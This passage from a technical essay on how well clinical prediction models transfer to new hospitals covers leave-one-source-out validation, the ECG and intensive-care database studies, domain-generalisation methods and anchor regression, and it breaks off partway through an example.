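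Having few sources also explains part of the larger spread. When the team sets aside a difficult source, the remaining ones are easier, so the forecast rises as the actual score falls. If each source shifts the score by a fixed amount, this stretches the errors by a factor of 5/4. The 4-fold forecasts hardly changed with the choice of source, so the spread of their errors, 0.113, is roughly the spread of the actual scores. Multiplying by 5/4 gives 0.141, close to the 0.137 in the table. With 50 sources the factor would be only 1.02, but the differences between sources would remain.

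### What the sources are and how they differ

One source in this study combines 11 unnamed Chinese hospitals, and another combines hospitals in Shaoxing and Ningbo. The team merged databases that shared an origin, which keeps closely related data from appearing in both the training and test data. But a score over 11 hospitals averages out the differences between them, so forecasts for single hospitals could be less accurate. Three of the five sources are Chinese, and together they supply over 70% of the recordings.

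To check that the sources differ, the team trained a network to identify which one a recording came from. Using the ECG, age and sex, the network was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always guessing the largest source. The diagnoses alone gave 62.5% accuracy.

A diagnostic model that can identify a recording's source can use it to predict the diagnosis. Of the 8,473 recordings with atrial flutter, a fast and regular rhythm disorder, 8,060 came from one source, Shaoxing and Ningbo. A model that only detected whether a recording came from this source would have an AUROC of 0.79 for atrial flutter in the pooled data, but 0.5 within any single source. Using this shortcut raises a model's score on random folds that include Shaoxing and Ningbo. The imbalance may come partly from labelling. In the other four sources atrial fibrillation is roughly 3 to 25 times as common as flutter,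 while in Shaoxing and Ningbo flutter is more than four times as common as fibrillation.

Being able to recognise a recording's source doesn't show that diagnosis will fail there. For the neural networks, the team padded shorter recordings with zeros to about 16 seconds and cropped longer ones. A network could therefore partly identify a source by the usual length of its recordings, which doesn't directly affect how the disease appears in the signal.

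Scores can also rise at a new source. Models trained on any one of the other sources scored highest at Shandong Provincial Hospital, and some test scores in these experiments exceeded the cross-validation estimate from the training source. Nearly 60% of the Shandong recordings are normal and 79% have a single label, so they may have been easier to classify.

The Shandong hospital also used a coding standard with no explicit code for sinus rhythm, so the team had to fill in this label. They assigned it to all normal recordings. For the abnormal ones, they trained a logistic regression on the other four sources to predict sinus rhythm from the remaining 16 labels. When Shandong is held out, some of its sinus rhythm labels therefore come from a model trained on the training sources. When another source is held out, its labels helped produce some of the Shandong labels used in training. Both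 cases break the separation between training and test data, but only one of the 17 labels is affected, and the effect on macro-AUC is probably small.

### The same rotation in medical statistics

Medical statisticians call this rotation internal-external cross-validation, because each test set comes from the study's own data but is external to the model it tests. In *A framework for developing implementing and evaluating clinical prediction models*, Debray (2013) credits the approach to Royston and colleagues, who proposed it for building survival models from the individual patient records of several studies. They used it to evaluate whether a model could still separate patients with better and worse prospects in an independent study. Debray also warns that an average model is misleading when study populations differ too much to combine usefully.

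Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) recommend the method in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, their guidance for the *BMJ*. They generally advise against reserving some centres for testing when developing a model. They recommend building the model on all the data, then repeating every step of the model-building with each centre left out in turn. A forest plot can show each centre's score with its confidence interval, and a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows true performance to differ between centres, can summarise the scores. Snell (2015) uses meta-analysis to estimate both average performance and the probability of good performance in a new population. The same reasoning gives a prediction interval for performance at a new hospital.

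Collins and colleagues describe a model that predicts deterioration in patients with covid-19. Its developers used data from 74,944 patients in nine regions of the United Kingdom and left out one region at a time. The c statistic, another name for the AUROC, was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. This suggests the model would perform similarly in another British region, but the nine regions shared a country and a disease, and probably differed much less than the ECG sources did.

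In their guidance, Collins and colleagues note that poor performance at a centre could lead developers to drop that centre and develop a new model. Dropping it may be justified if its records are faulty, but the scores at the remaining centres are then weaker evidence about performance at a new hospital, which might resemble the dropped one.

Refitting on every hospital avoids wasting data, though unlike the machine-learning protocol, it leaves no unseen hospital for testing the final model. Parsons, Blythe and colleagues (2024), in *An Electronic Medical Record–Based Prognostic Model for Inpatient Falls*, used 1,107,556 admissions to five Australian hospitals. Leaving out the largest hospital reduced the falls available for training from 6,004 to 2,977 and removed nearly all the neurosurgery, spinal, geriatric and psychogeriatric admissions. The model without that hospital had 22 parameters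 instead of 26, presumably because it could no longer estimate effects for those four services. A model that includes them is more useful, so the team fitted the final version to all five hospitals.

*Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends using all patients for the final model. Its examples include models for patients with HIV in Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and Malawi, which researchers tested by leaving out one country at a time. Each test model was trained on data from only two countries, so pessimism could matter most here.

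Refitting produces a final model that nobody has tested, though more data should make it at least as good on average as the models in the rotation. In the falls study, the AUROC was 0.899 a day after admission, but the predicted risks were too high at some hospitals and too low at others, and refitting isn't guaranteed to fix this. Collins and colleagues and Efthimiou and colleagues both want later, separate studies to evaluate the finished model in new places. If developers also use the rotation to choose between models, the chosen model's score tends to overestimate how well it will perform.

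*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) explains TRIPOD-Cluster, a 19-item reporting checklist for studies whose data come from several hospitals, studies or other clusters. Under the checklist, researchers should report performance with uncertainty intervals, both overall and for each cluster, and describe how they measured the variation between clusters. In validation studies, they should also report any differences in definitions and compare their patients with those in the development data. The checklist doesn't prescribe how to conduct a study.

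Comparing the patients helps readers interpret a change in score. Debray and colleagues describe a model that predicts poor outcomes after brain injury. Its c statistic was 0.740 in the trial it was developed on and 0.779 in another trial. Further analysis attributed much of the improvement to a more varied group of patients, since a model can rank patients more easily when they differ more.

### Hospitals as draws from a population

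Geras and Sutton (2013), in *Multiple-source cross-validation*, worked out mathematically what the rotation estimates. They assume that each source $k$ has parameters $\beta_k$, which determine how its data arise, and that these parameters are independent draws from one unknown distribution $p(\beta)$. The target is the out-of-source error, the expected error on a source newly drawn from that distribution. With $K$ equally large sources $S_1,\dots,S_K$, the expected value of the leave-source-out estimate is

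$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu] = \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(g_{S_1,\dots,S_{K-1}}(X),\,Y\big)\big],$$

where $g_{S_1,\dots,S_{K-1}}$ is the predictor trained on $K-1$ sources, $L$ is the loss, and $(X,Y)$ is a case from a new source.

If all the sources are drawn from the same distribution, the source left out relates to the others as a new source would, so it can stand in for one. The estimate is therefore unbiased for a model trained on $K-1$ sources and slightly biased, usually too pessimistic, for a model trained on all $K$. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't estimate the out-of-source error, however much data it uses, because its test cases come from the training sources.

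Geras and Sutton tested this on Amazon reviews from ten product categories, treating each category as a source. A simple classifier had to tell positive from negative reviews, with 1,000 of each per category. Leave-source-out estimates were slightly pessimistic but converged on the true out-of-source error as the amount of training data grew, while ordinary cross-validation stayed too optimistic. Leave-source-out estimates also varied more.

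They prove that the variance of the leave-source-out estimate has no unbiased estimator, and propose better approximations than existing ones. But they measured this variance by drawing repeated samples of reviews from the same categories. For hospitals, this is equivalent to measuring the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients at each one, without the uncertainty from which hospitals happen to be in the dataset.

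Afendras and Markatou (2016), in *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures*, object that equal source sizes are unrealistic and that the definition of the error can give strange results. They consider three sources with ten observations each, variance 1, and means of $-\mu$, 0 and $\mu$, and predict each new observation with the average of the training data. If they leave out the middle source, the expected squared error is 1.05 however large $\mu$ is, because the means of the two outer sources average to 0, the mean of the middle source.

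Their alternative keeps the set of sources fixed and trains on one source at a time. It gives an average error of $1.1 + 2\mu^2$ over the three sources, against $1.05 + 1.5\mu^2$ for Geras and Sutton's version. For a developer who intends to pool several hospitals, Geras and Sutton's version is closer to what will happen, and the low error for the middle source is correct. Still, a single held-out score can depend heavily on where the hospital lies relative to the others. In this example, with $\mu=2$, the error is 1.05 at the middle source and 10.05 at either outer one.

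In the notation for average risk, $p(\beta)$ corresponds to $Q$, the distribution of hospitals the model might meet. The unbiasedness result therefore supports a claim about average risk, provided the hospitals in the dataset are drawn from $Q$. Hospitals that publish databases are hardly a random sample of all hospitals. The five ECG sources might be treated as a sample of institutions that share recordings, but performance on such a sample is a poor guide to performance at a rural clinic with old equipment.

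Even when the condition holds, the result doesn't support a claim about a chosen intervention. The shortcut model from the invented hospitals had an error of 0.5 at $a=1$ and 3.5 at $a=-1$. If one hospital in fifty has $a=-1$ and the rest have $a=1$, the model's average risk is 0.56. When a team scores the model, with its weights fixed, at five randomly chosen hospitals, all five have $a=1$ about nine times in ten, and the mean error is 0.5. Otherwise the mean is 1.1 or more. The mean is an unbiased estimate of the average risk, but most teams wouldn't test at a hospital where the error is seven times as large. To find out what happens when $a$ becomes −1, a team has to test the model on data where that change has occurred.

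## Intensive-care databases: a large drop between four databases, almost none within one

Intensive care is a good field for measuring how much accuracy a model loses at a new hospital, because several large databases are open to researchers and one of them, eICU, covers 208 hospitals. Models can lose a lot of accuracy when moved from one database to another, but they lose almost none when moved between regions or hospitals within a single database.

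### Four databases and three outcomes

The large losses come from the four-database study by Rockenschaub and colleagues. They started with 334,812 stays and kept 311,400 after removing children and stays with too little data. Of these, 182,774 came from eICU, 75,652 from MIMIC IV (one American hospital), 32,338 from HiRID (Switzerland) and 20,636 from AUMCdb (the Netherlands).

The team trained neural networks to predict three outcomes: death in the intensive-care unit, sepsis, and acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function). The networks predicted death once per stay, 24 hours after admission, and predicted every hour whether sepsis or kidney injury would begin within the next six hours. The team trained networks on each database separately and scored them on all four. They also trained networks on three databases together and scored them on the fourth.

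*The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2024) gives AUROCs at the training hospital of 0.838 to 0.869 for death, 0.823 to 0.866 for kidney injury and 0.749 to 0.824 for sepsis. At other hospitals the AUROC fell by as much as 0.200. The 2023 preprint has detailed tables, whose figures differ slightly from the journal version's. The table below uses the preprint's results for a recurrent network, which processes a patient's record hour by hour.

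| Outcome | Test database | Local model | Models from one other database | Pooled model from the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | AUMCdb | 0.839 | 0.753–0.825 | 0.819 |
| Death | HiRID | 0.859 | 0.746–0.808 | 0.791 |
| Death | eICU | 0.856 | 0.730–0.821 | 0.827 |
| Death | MIMIC | 0.869 | 0.756–0.848 | 0.833 |
| Kidney injury | AUMCdb | 0.885 | 0.704–0.884 | 0.856 |
| Kidney injury | HiRID | 0.826 | 0.645–0.709 | 0.683 |
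| Kidney injury | eICU | 0.875 | 0.640–0.842 | 0.804 |
| Kidney injury | MIMIC | 0.876 | 0.641–0.848 | 0.835 |
| Sepsis | AUMCdb | 0.753 | 0.697–0.723 | 0.742 |
| Sepsis | HiRID | 0.785 | 0.672–0.722 | 0.746 |
| Sepsis | eICU | 0.741 | 0.597–0.697 | 0.711 |
| Sepsis | MIMIC | 0.816 | 0.657–0.764 | 0.787 |

Pooling recovered much of the loss. In every row the pooled model did better than the worst single-database model, often by 0.1 or more. It beat the best one in all four sepsis rows and one of the four rows for death, but did worse in all four kidney-injury rows. Rockenschaub and colleagues describe its performance as roughly on par with the best single source. Pooling is therefore useful to a developer who can't know beforehand which source will suit a new hospital.

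In these data, though, guessing that the best single source was one of the two largest databases, eICU or MIMIC, would have worked nearly as well, since this was true in 11 of the 12 rows. The team's formula for pooled training gives each database equal weight whatever its size, so the two small European databases, whose models mostly transferred worse, counted as much as the large American ones. This may be why pooling fell short for kidney injury.

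HiRID stands out for kidney injury, where the pooled model scored 0.683 and the local model 0.826. Some of the gap may come from how the databases record urine output, since low output is one of the two criteria for kidney injury. HiRID records the rate directly, while for the other databases the team had to calculate it from the volume and the time since the last measurement. When the team added HiRID's own data to the training set, the pooled model's score rose to 0.815.

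The pooled models also had worse calibration, meaning their predicted risks matched the observed frequencies less well. They often overestimated risk at the held-out database. This is probably partly because the outcomes were more common in some databases than others, with deaths ranging from 5.5% of eligible stays in eICU to 15.8% in AUMCdb. Suppose a model is trained on hospitals where 10% of patients die and tested on one where 5% do, but the patients who die look the same in both places, and so do the survivors. By Bayes' rule, patients with a predicted risk of 20% then have a true risk of 10.6%. Correcting the predictions would leave patients in the same order, so the error doesn't affect the AUROC.

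### Five special methods against pooled training

The team also tried five domain-generalisation methods, which are all designed to make a model learn relationships that hold in more than one database. CORAL makes the network's internal representations of patients statistically similar across databases, and Fishr does the same for the gradients of the loss. VREx, a form of risk extrapolation, penalises differences in the loss between databases. MLDG uses some training databases as simulated test sets and favours updates that also reduce the loss on them. GroupDRO puts more weight on whichever training database currently has the highest loss.

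None of them consistently did better than pooled training. For kidney injury, VREx raised the AUROC on HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754, the largest gain in the study, but lowered it on eICU from 0.804 to 0.656 and on MIMIC from 0.835 to 0.746. A developer would have had no obvious way to predict whether VREx would help or hurt at a new hospital. Fishr did even worse on sepsis, scoring between 0.562 and 0.616, compared with 0.711 to 0.787 for pooled training.

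Bellot and van der Schaar's objection that the right predictor need not have equal losses probably applies here, because kidney injury occurred in 18.6% of eligible stays in AUMCdb and 41.7% in MIMIC. However, the objection doesn't explain why the method helped on HiRID.

GroupDRO was the safest of the five. It was never significantly worse than pooled training and was significantly better in 2 of 12 comparisons. But the significance threshold was a lenient p < 0.1, and a few of the 60 comparisons in total would pass it by chance. The tests also compared repeated training runs on the same four databases, so they can show that a gain on MIMIC would recur with retraining, but not that it would recur at a different hospital.

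Rockenschaub and colleagues note that the result agrees with a large benchmark in image classification. They suggest that three training databases may be too few for the methods to detect what is invariant. But more hospitals would also improve pooled training, so they ask whether the special methods help most at some intermediate number of hospitals. The same difficulty arose with the invented hospitals.

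### What a local model corrects

Subtracting a model's score at a new hospital from its score at home can understate the loss. In an example from Rockenschaub and colleagues, a sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.749 at home and 0.769 on MIMIC, which suggests no loss. But a model trained on MIMIC's own data scored 0.824 there. MIMIC's patients were easier to rank, at least with the data available, and the eICU model missed most of that advantage.

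To separate the two effects, write $A_{s\to t}$ for the score on database $t$ of a model trained on database $s$. Then

$$A_{s\to s}-A_{s\to t} = (A_{s\to s}-A_{t\to t}) + (A_{t\to t}-A_{s\to t}).$$

The left-hand side is the raw drop. The first bracket compares two models, each trained and tested on its own database, so it reflects how much harder the new database is, including the effects of case mix and the quality of the records and labels. The second bracket is the gap to the local model. It compares two models on the same patients, so it is the better measure of the performance lost by training elsewhere.

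The sepsis results for the recurrent network show how different the two measures can be:

| Sepsis model | Score at home | Score at new database | Local model there | Raw drop | Gap to local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU to MIMIC | 0.741 | 0.764 | 0.816 | −0.023 | 0.052 |
| MIMIC to eICU | 0.816 | 0.697 | 0.741 | 0.119 | 0.044 |

Judged by the raw drop, one model improved slightly and the other failed badly, but both fell short of the local model by about the same amount. Comparing with the local model can also make a loss look larger. For kidney injury, a model trained on AUMCdb fell by 0.210 when scored on eICU, which left it 0.200 below the local model. A model trained on HiRID fell by only 0.185 when scored on MIMIC, but it was 0.235 below the local model there and so further from what was achievable.

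Averages of raw drops are hard to interpret for the same reason. The systematic review *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, by Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, found a mean change in AUROC of −0.037 in external data, with a reduction of more than 0.05 in 49.5% of studies. It lists differences in case mix and the repeated use of the same few datasets among the obstacles to interpreting these numbers.

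Hospitals sometimes make the local comparison. Researchers at a university hospital in Leiden, the Netherlands, tested an existing model that predicts readmission or death within a week of leaving intensive care. According to HealthITAnalytics' *Retraining Improves Performance of ICU Predictive Analytics Model*, the original model had an AUROC of 0.72 among 10,052 discharged patients, and retrained versions reached 0.79. From the 0.72 alone, the hospital couldn't have known whether its patients were hard to predict or the model was a poor fit.

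A local model is a good reference only if it had enough training data. AUMCdb has just 764 stays with sepsis, and the local model there scored 0.753. A model trained on all four databases, including AUMCdb, reached 0.808, so the local model's score was at least 0.055 below what was achievable. Its small lead over the pooled model from the other three databases, which scored 0.742, is therefore weak evidence that little was lost by training elsewhere.

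Which model performs best can depend on the amount of local data. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026), which moved models between European and American hospitals, found that external models can be useful when a hospital has little or no data of its own. With small or medium amounts, simple local models tended to be preferable, and complex ones were superior only with large local datasets. A team can avoid relying on a single local model for comparison by training several on different amounts of local data. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (2026) did this with 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the new database's training data.

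### A prediction interval for a fifth database

Suppose a developer wants to know how a pooled model for death would score on a fifth database. The four held-out scores are 0.819, 0.791, 0.827 and 0.833, with a mean of 0.8175 and a standard deviation $s$ of 0.0186. If scores across databases follow a normal distribution and these four are independent draws from it, a 95% prediction interval is

$$0.8175 \pm 3.18\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac14} \approx 0.75 \text{ to } 0.88.$$

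The factor 3.18 comes from the t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Under the root, the 1 accounts for the new database's deviation from the mean, and the $\tfrac14$ for the uncertainty in a mean of four scores. The standard errors over repeated training runs were 0.002 to 0.006, so most of the spread comes from differences between databases.

The independence assumption is false here because any two of the four pooled models share two of their three training databases. It was also false for the errors in the ECG study.

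Four points are also very few for estimating a standard deviation. The preprint contains a second set of pooled results for the same type of network, with scores of 0.827, 0.785, 0.828 and 0.839. Each is within 0.008 of its counterpart in the first set, but the interval widens to between 0.73 and 0.90. The formula gives 0.64 to 0.86 for sepsis and 0.52 to 1.07 for kidney injury, although a score above 1 is impossible. Working on a transformed scale would keep the upper end below 1, but the kidney injury scores would still be almost no help in predicting the score on a fifth database.

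Rockenschaub and colleagues used the four major open-source intensive-care databases that existed at the time, not a random sample of databases. All four came from the United States and Europe, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the findings apply elsewhere.

The interval also reflects both how difficult the new database is and how poorly the model transfers to it. The same formula, applied to the gap between the local and pooled models, gives a range from −0.04 to 0.11, so a pooled model might do slightly better than a local model at a fifth database, or a good deal worse.

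### Regions and hospitals inside eICU

Johnson and colleagues expected a model trained at one institution to do considerably worse in other intensive-care units, even those using the same vendor to collect data, because care and recording practices differ. Two attempts to measure such losses across eICU's 208 hospitals, which seem ideal for the purpose, found hardly any.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, treated regions of the United States as environments. They predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of records for 30,680 patients. They trained on the Midwest, West and Northeast, and held out the South because its demographics appeared the most distinct.

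Pooled training on the other regions scored 0.879 in the South, compared with 0.852 for a local model trained on southern patients and 0.878 for a model trained on all regions. The seven domain-generalisation methods scored between 0.856 and 0.876, all slightly below pooled training. Where a method had an adjustable penalty for differences between regions, the mildest setting did best. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the South was probably not a meaningfully new environment, and that it would be unfair to judge the methods there. The pooled model's advantage over the local one may reflect more data, since the training regions had 18,007 patients and the South had 10,827.

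The same team did find a gap in chest X-rays, where the environments were four separately assembled datasets. They trained on two American datasets, used another for validation in some experiments, and held out PadChest, the only non-American one. Across eight diagnoses, a model trained on the pooled data scored 0.862 on PadChest, compared with 0.894 for a model trained on PadChest itself. For pneumonia alone, the scores were 0.718 and 0.841. As with the intensive-care data, performance was lower when the model was tested on an independently built dataset.

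The South may just have been the wrong region to hold out. Spathis and Hyland (2022), in *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Multi-center Critical Care Data*, therefore searched eICU for hospitals where models fail. Using the same task, they kept the 127 hospitals with at least 50 patients and held out each in turn. They ranked the hospitals by how far the AUROC fell below the score for new patients from the training hospitals. From the worst fifth, they chose 12 of the larger hospitals as a test set and 8 others for validation.

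On those 12 hospitals, a pooled model trained on the remaining hospitals and a local model trained on the 12 both scored 0.71, while a model trained on all the hospitals scored 0.72. The local model had only 1,525 training patients against the pooled model's 17,962, so the researchers repeated the comparison with about 1,525 training patients for each model. The pooled model then scored 0.68, the local model 0.67 and the model trained on a mixture of both groups 0.69. Access to the test hospitals' own data brought no clear benefit in either comparison.

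During the search, models had scored 0.84 to 0.88 on new patients from the training hospitals. The raw drop to these 12 hospitals was therefore around 0.15, close to the worst losses between databases, while the gap to the local model was about zero. The local comparison changes the conclusion because it shows that the 12 hospitals were hard for every model, including one trained on their own patients.

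Some of these hospitals may not have been hard. A standard approximation puts the standard error of an AUROC of 0.86 at about 0.05 for a hospital with 200 patients and 22 deaths. If the model's true performance were the same at 127 hospitals of this size, the lowest score would still typically be about 0.13 below the average. Hospitals chosen for their low scores will therefore include many that scored low by chance. Spathis and Hyland found the large drops almost entirely among hospitals with 100 to 400 patients and none among the few largest. They suggest comparing the ranking with a simulation in which all hospitals are equally easy, but did not run one.

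Their result is also too imprecise to show that no gap exists. The 95% intervals on the 12 hospitals ran from about 0.63 to 0.79. In the comparison between the four databases, local and pooled models for predicting death differed by 0.02 to 0.07, and a gap of that size could easily go unnoticed with intervals this wide. Spathis and Hyland call their findings inconclusive for this reason and recommend comparing two models on the same resampled patients, which would remove much of the shared noise.

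The search did show that the South was an unpromising choice. Held-out scores tended to be lowest in the Midwest and among hospitals with no recorded region. They were also moderately lower where patients were older, but showed no relation to the ratio of men to women.

### Shifts that the researchers made themselves

Zhang and colleagues found no natural gap in the South, so they created shifts of known type and strength. In the clearest version, they gave the model an extra input that was a copy of the outcome with some entries flipped. The flip rates in the training regions were 0%, 10% and 20%, so the copy was an excellent predictor there. In the South, they flipped 90% of the entries, so the copy was usually the opposite of the outcome.

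Pooled training scored 0.305 there, much worse than chance, because the model had learned to rely on the copy. It had scored 0.879 without the extra input. The best domain-generalisation method reached only 0.400. When the average flip rate in training was 30% instead of 10%, pooled training scored 0.694 and the best domain-generalisation method 0.726. At 50%, where the copy carries no information on average, pooled training recovered to 0.865. The domain-generalisation methods had a clear advantage only when the shortcut was extremely strong, and even then the resulting models were useless.

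Choosing models differently helped more than changing the training method. The results above come from models selected on patients from the training regions. Zhang and colleagues also selected models on a separate group of patients from hospitals with no recorded region, and flipped half the copies in that group's data. With the strongest shortcut, selecting on this group raised the score of pooled training from 0.305 to 0.678, and the best special method then reached 0.733. But the developer needs data from an environment where the shortcut has already weakened.

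A second type of shift added noise to the patients' admission weight. In the training regions, the noise tended to be higher for patients who died, and in the South it tended to be lower. Pooled training scored 0.388. The score rose to 0.556 when the strength of the link between noise and death varied more between the training regions, as expected from the invented hospitals.

The researchers created a third type of shift by removing patients rather than changing the inputs. In the remaining Midwest data, 80% of the men but only 5% of the women died. In the South, 10% of the men and 50% of the women died. A pooled model scored 0.766 in the South without gender as an input and 0.652 with it. No special method consistently improved on either result. Selective admission or record-keeping could produce this type of shift, though hardly one so extreme.

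These experiments also show a limit of comparing against a local model. In the South with 90% of copies flipped, the local model scored 0.963, because a copy that is nearly always wrong is as informative as one that is nearly always right. A model trained without southern data could not be expected to learn this. The gap to the local model therefore includes the benefit of a local shortcut, and a predictor that sensibly ignored the copy would still appear to fall about 0.08 short of what was achievable.

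Unlike the region test, an induced shift shows what happens when a strong shortcut reverses, as at $a=-1$ among the invented hospitals. It doesn't measure how often real hospitals differ in this way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their shifts are simple and extreme, often with a single variable to avoid, whereas real shortcuts are subtler. Spathis and Hyland add that a method that succeeded on such shifts might still not help with natural ones.

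### Why eICU shows so little loss

The two sets of results are closer than they first appear, because the 0.2 drop in AUROC came from a model trained on one database to predict kidney injury, while the eICU studies predicted death with models trained on many hospitals. A fair comparison uses models trained on pooled data to predict death in both cases. Between databases, these models scored 0.02 to 0.07 below the local models. Within eICU, the pooled model was ahead by 0.027 in the South and level with the local models at the 12 selected hospitals. A difference of a few hundredths still needs explaining.

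Rockenschaub and colleagues think performance barely drops between hospitals within eICU because the database includes so many of them. With over 200 hospitals, almost every one left out will have a similar one in the training set. This fits their finding that pooling only three databases already helped, and the journal version concludes that good performance at a new hospital depended on including compatible hospitals in training. If they are right, a good held-out score in eICU is evidence about new hospitals that resemble some of the 208, but is only weak evidence about a hospital unlike all of them.

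Their own tables give some reason for doubt. MIMIC comes from a single hospital, yet models trained on it transferred to the European databases about as well as those trained on eICU. In predicting death, the MIMIC models scored 0.816 on AUMCdb and 0.808 on HiRID, compared with 0.825 and 0.800 for the eICU models. Training on a variety of hospitals evidently isn't the only way to get a model that transfers. MIMIC's size may have helped, since it has far more patients than either European database, but it is less than half the size of eICU.

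Spathis and Hyland suspect instead that eICU's creators removed differences in how hospitals record data when they extensively harmonised and processed the database. Researchers also harmonised the four databases, but only after separate teams had built them, and harmonisation can't recover microbiology results that a database never contained.

Researchers remove more of the variation when they select hospitals. Rockenschaub and colleagues excluded 80 of eICU's 208 hospitals from the sepsis task because they had no sepsis cases, which probably reflects poor recording more than healthy patients. Spathis and Hyland dropped 81 hospitals with few patients. Both exclusions are reasonable, since nobody can compute an AUROC without cases. But the excluded hospitals likely include those with the most unusual records, and a model installed at one of them would still have to work on those records.

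The choice of outcome may matter as much as the choice of hospitals. Spathis and Hyland point out that the probability of death given a patient's measurements might not change much between hospitals, and propose trying length of stay, which depends more on how a hospital operates. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (2026) supports this idea. Across four intensive-care databases, a mortality model trained on MIMIC was a good starting point for retraining elsewhere. A time-to-discharge model transferred very little, and training a new one locally worked as well or better. The mortality models performed best after local retraining, so this is more evidence about adapting a model to a new hospital than about using it there unchanged.

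Differences in the inputs could also contribute. Spathis and Hyland used mainly vital signs, measures of consciousness and basic facts about the patient, with few laboratory results and no indicators of which values were missing. These inputs reveal little about test-ordering habits, which served as the shortcut in the sepsis example. The four-database models used 39 laboratory variables and the missing-value indicators.

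An experiment inside eICU could help to separate these explanations. Both eICU studies trained on many hospitals at once, so neither shows how well a model trained at one eICU hospital would perform at another. A team could train on one, five and then fifty hospitals, while keeping the number of patients, the outcome and the test hospitals the same. If training on many hospitals prevents a drop in performance, the gap to a local model should start wide and shrink as hospitals are added. If harmonisation has removed the differences between hospitals, the gap should be narrow from the start. Repeating the experiment for kidney injury or discharge, with and without the missing-value indicators, would show how much the outcome and the inputs matter.

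## Nine intensive-care databases and a causal training method

Four databases were too few to predict the score on a fifth, and three training databases may have been too few for the special methods to learn from. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) ran the test on nine databases from three continents, with about 400,000 patients. They also tried anchor regression, which the earlier comparisons did not include. Its inventors proved which interventions it protects against, so the study is a chance to see how much such a guarantee helps on hospital data.

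### Six databases in rotation and three set apart

The team predicted four outcomes: circulatory failure within 8 hours, severe kidney injury within 48 hours, the logarithm of blood lactate 4 hours ahead, and the logarithm of blood creatinine 24 hours ahead. High lactate is part of the definition of circulatory failure, and high creatinine is a sign of kidney injury.

The researchers held out each of six core databases in turn and trained on the other five. They also trained models on all six and tested them on the remaining three databases. Before the experiments, they labelled these three "truly out-of-distribution" because their patients or variables differed most. NWICU has sparser data, PICdb comes from a children's hospital, and the Zigong database includes only patients with a suspected infection.

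| Database | Country | Years | Stays | Role | Average log-creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb | Netherlands | 2003–2016 | 22,897 | core | 0.22 |
| eICU | United States | 2015–2016 | 188,257 | core | 0.23 |
| HiRID | Switzerland | 2008–2016 | 33,586 | core | 0.12 |
| MIMIC-III (part) | United States | 2001–2008 | 34,154 | core | 0.23 |
| MIMIC-IV | United States | 2008–2022 | 93,679 | core | 0.27 |
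| SICdb | Austria | 2013–2021 | 27,115 | core | 0.12 |
| NWICU | United States | 2020–2022 | 28,150 | set apart | 0.25 |
| PICdb | China | 2010–2018 | 13,516 | set apart | −0.38 |
| Zigong | China | 2019–2020 | 2,583 | set apart | 0.05 |

Choosing the dissimilar databases in advance avoids a problem that Spathis and Hyland had, where a database could end up in the difficult group because it scored low by chance.

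The six core databases come from five sources, because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both contain patients from the same Boston hospital, which changed its record system in 2008. When the team held out MIMIC-IV, the model had already trained on the hospital's earlier patients. This tested the model on a new period and a new record system more than on a new hospital.

The labels also differ in the three databases that the team set apart. PICdb and Zigong have very few blood-pressure readings, so the team counted a missing reading as normal when deciding that a patient did not have circulatory failure. It treated missing urine measurements similarly in all three databases. Some of the shift in these databases therefore comes from the labels. Lactate and creatinine largely avoid this problem because they are measured values.

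### How anchor regression works

Londschien and colleagues explain the idea with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. These drugs should affect blood pressure in the same way everywhere. Their use is also associated with higher mortality, because doctors give them to severely ill patients, and this association can change with a hospital's treatment policy. Anchor regression penalises a model for errors that differ between environments. The anchor is the variable that marks the environment, in this case the database.

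A residual is the actual outcome minus the prediction. For a linear model with weights $b$, let $m_e$ be the mean residual in database $e$, $V_e$ the variance of the residuals around that mean, and $n_e$ the number of records. Ordinary least squares, which is pooled training for a linear model, minimises the sum of squared residuals, or $\sum_e n_e(V_e + m_e^2)$. Anchor regression minimises

$$\sum_e n_e\,(V_e + \gamma\, m_e^2).$$

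At $\gamma = 1$, this is pooled training. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to the mean residuals, which reduces the tendency to predict systematically too high in one database and too low in another, but makes errors on individual patients somewhat larger.

In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) proved what this achieves when the data follow a particular linear causal model. In their model, every environment has the same equations and noise, but each environment $e$ adds its own constant shift $v_e$ to some variables. The shift can affect the inputs, the outcome or unobserved causes, and passes through the equations to whatever depends on them.

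The proof is short. Because everything is linear, a residual is the sum of a noise part and a shift part. The noise part has the same variance $V$ in every environment. The shift part is constant within an environment, and it is the mean residual. A new hospital with shift $v$ therefore has an expected squared error of $V + m(v)^2$, where $m(v)$ is the mean residual that the shift produces. Now consider all shifts in the directions seen in training, with a squared size of at most $\gamma$ times the training average. Over this set, the largest possible $m(v)^2$ is $\gamma$ times the average of the $m_e^2$ in the training data, so

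$$\max_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y - X^\top b)^2\big] = V + \gamma\sum_e p_e\, m_e^2,$$

where $p_e$ is the share of records from environment $e$. The right-hand side is the anchor loss divided by the number of records. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the worst-case risk over that set of shifts, which is the set $\mathcal{P}$ that a claim about worst-case risk has to state.

One of their examples shows the trade-off. For illustration, let $X$ be the dose of a drug that strains the kidneys, $H$ the severity of a patient's illness, which nobody records, and $Y$ the damage to the kidneys:

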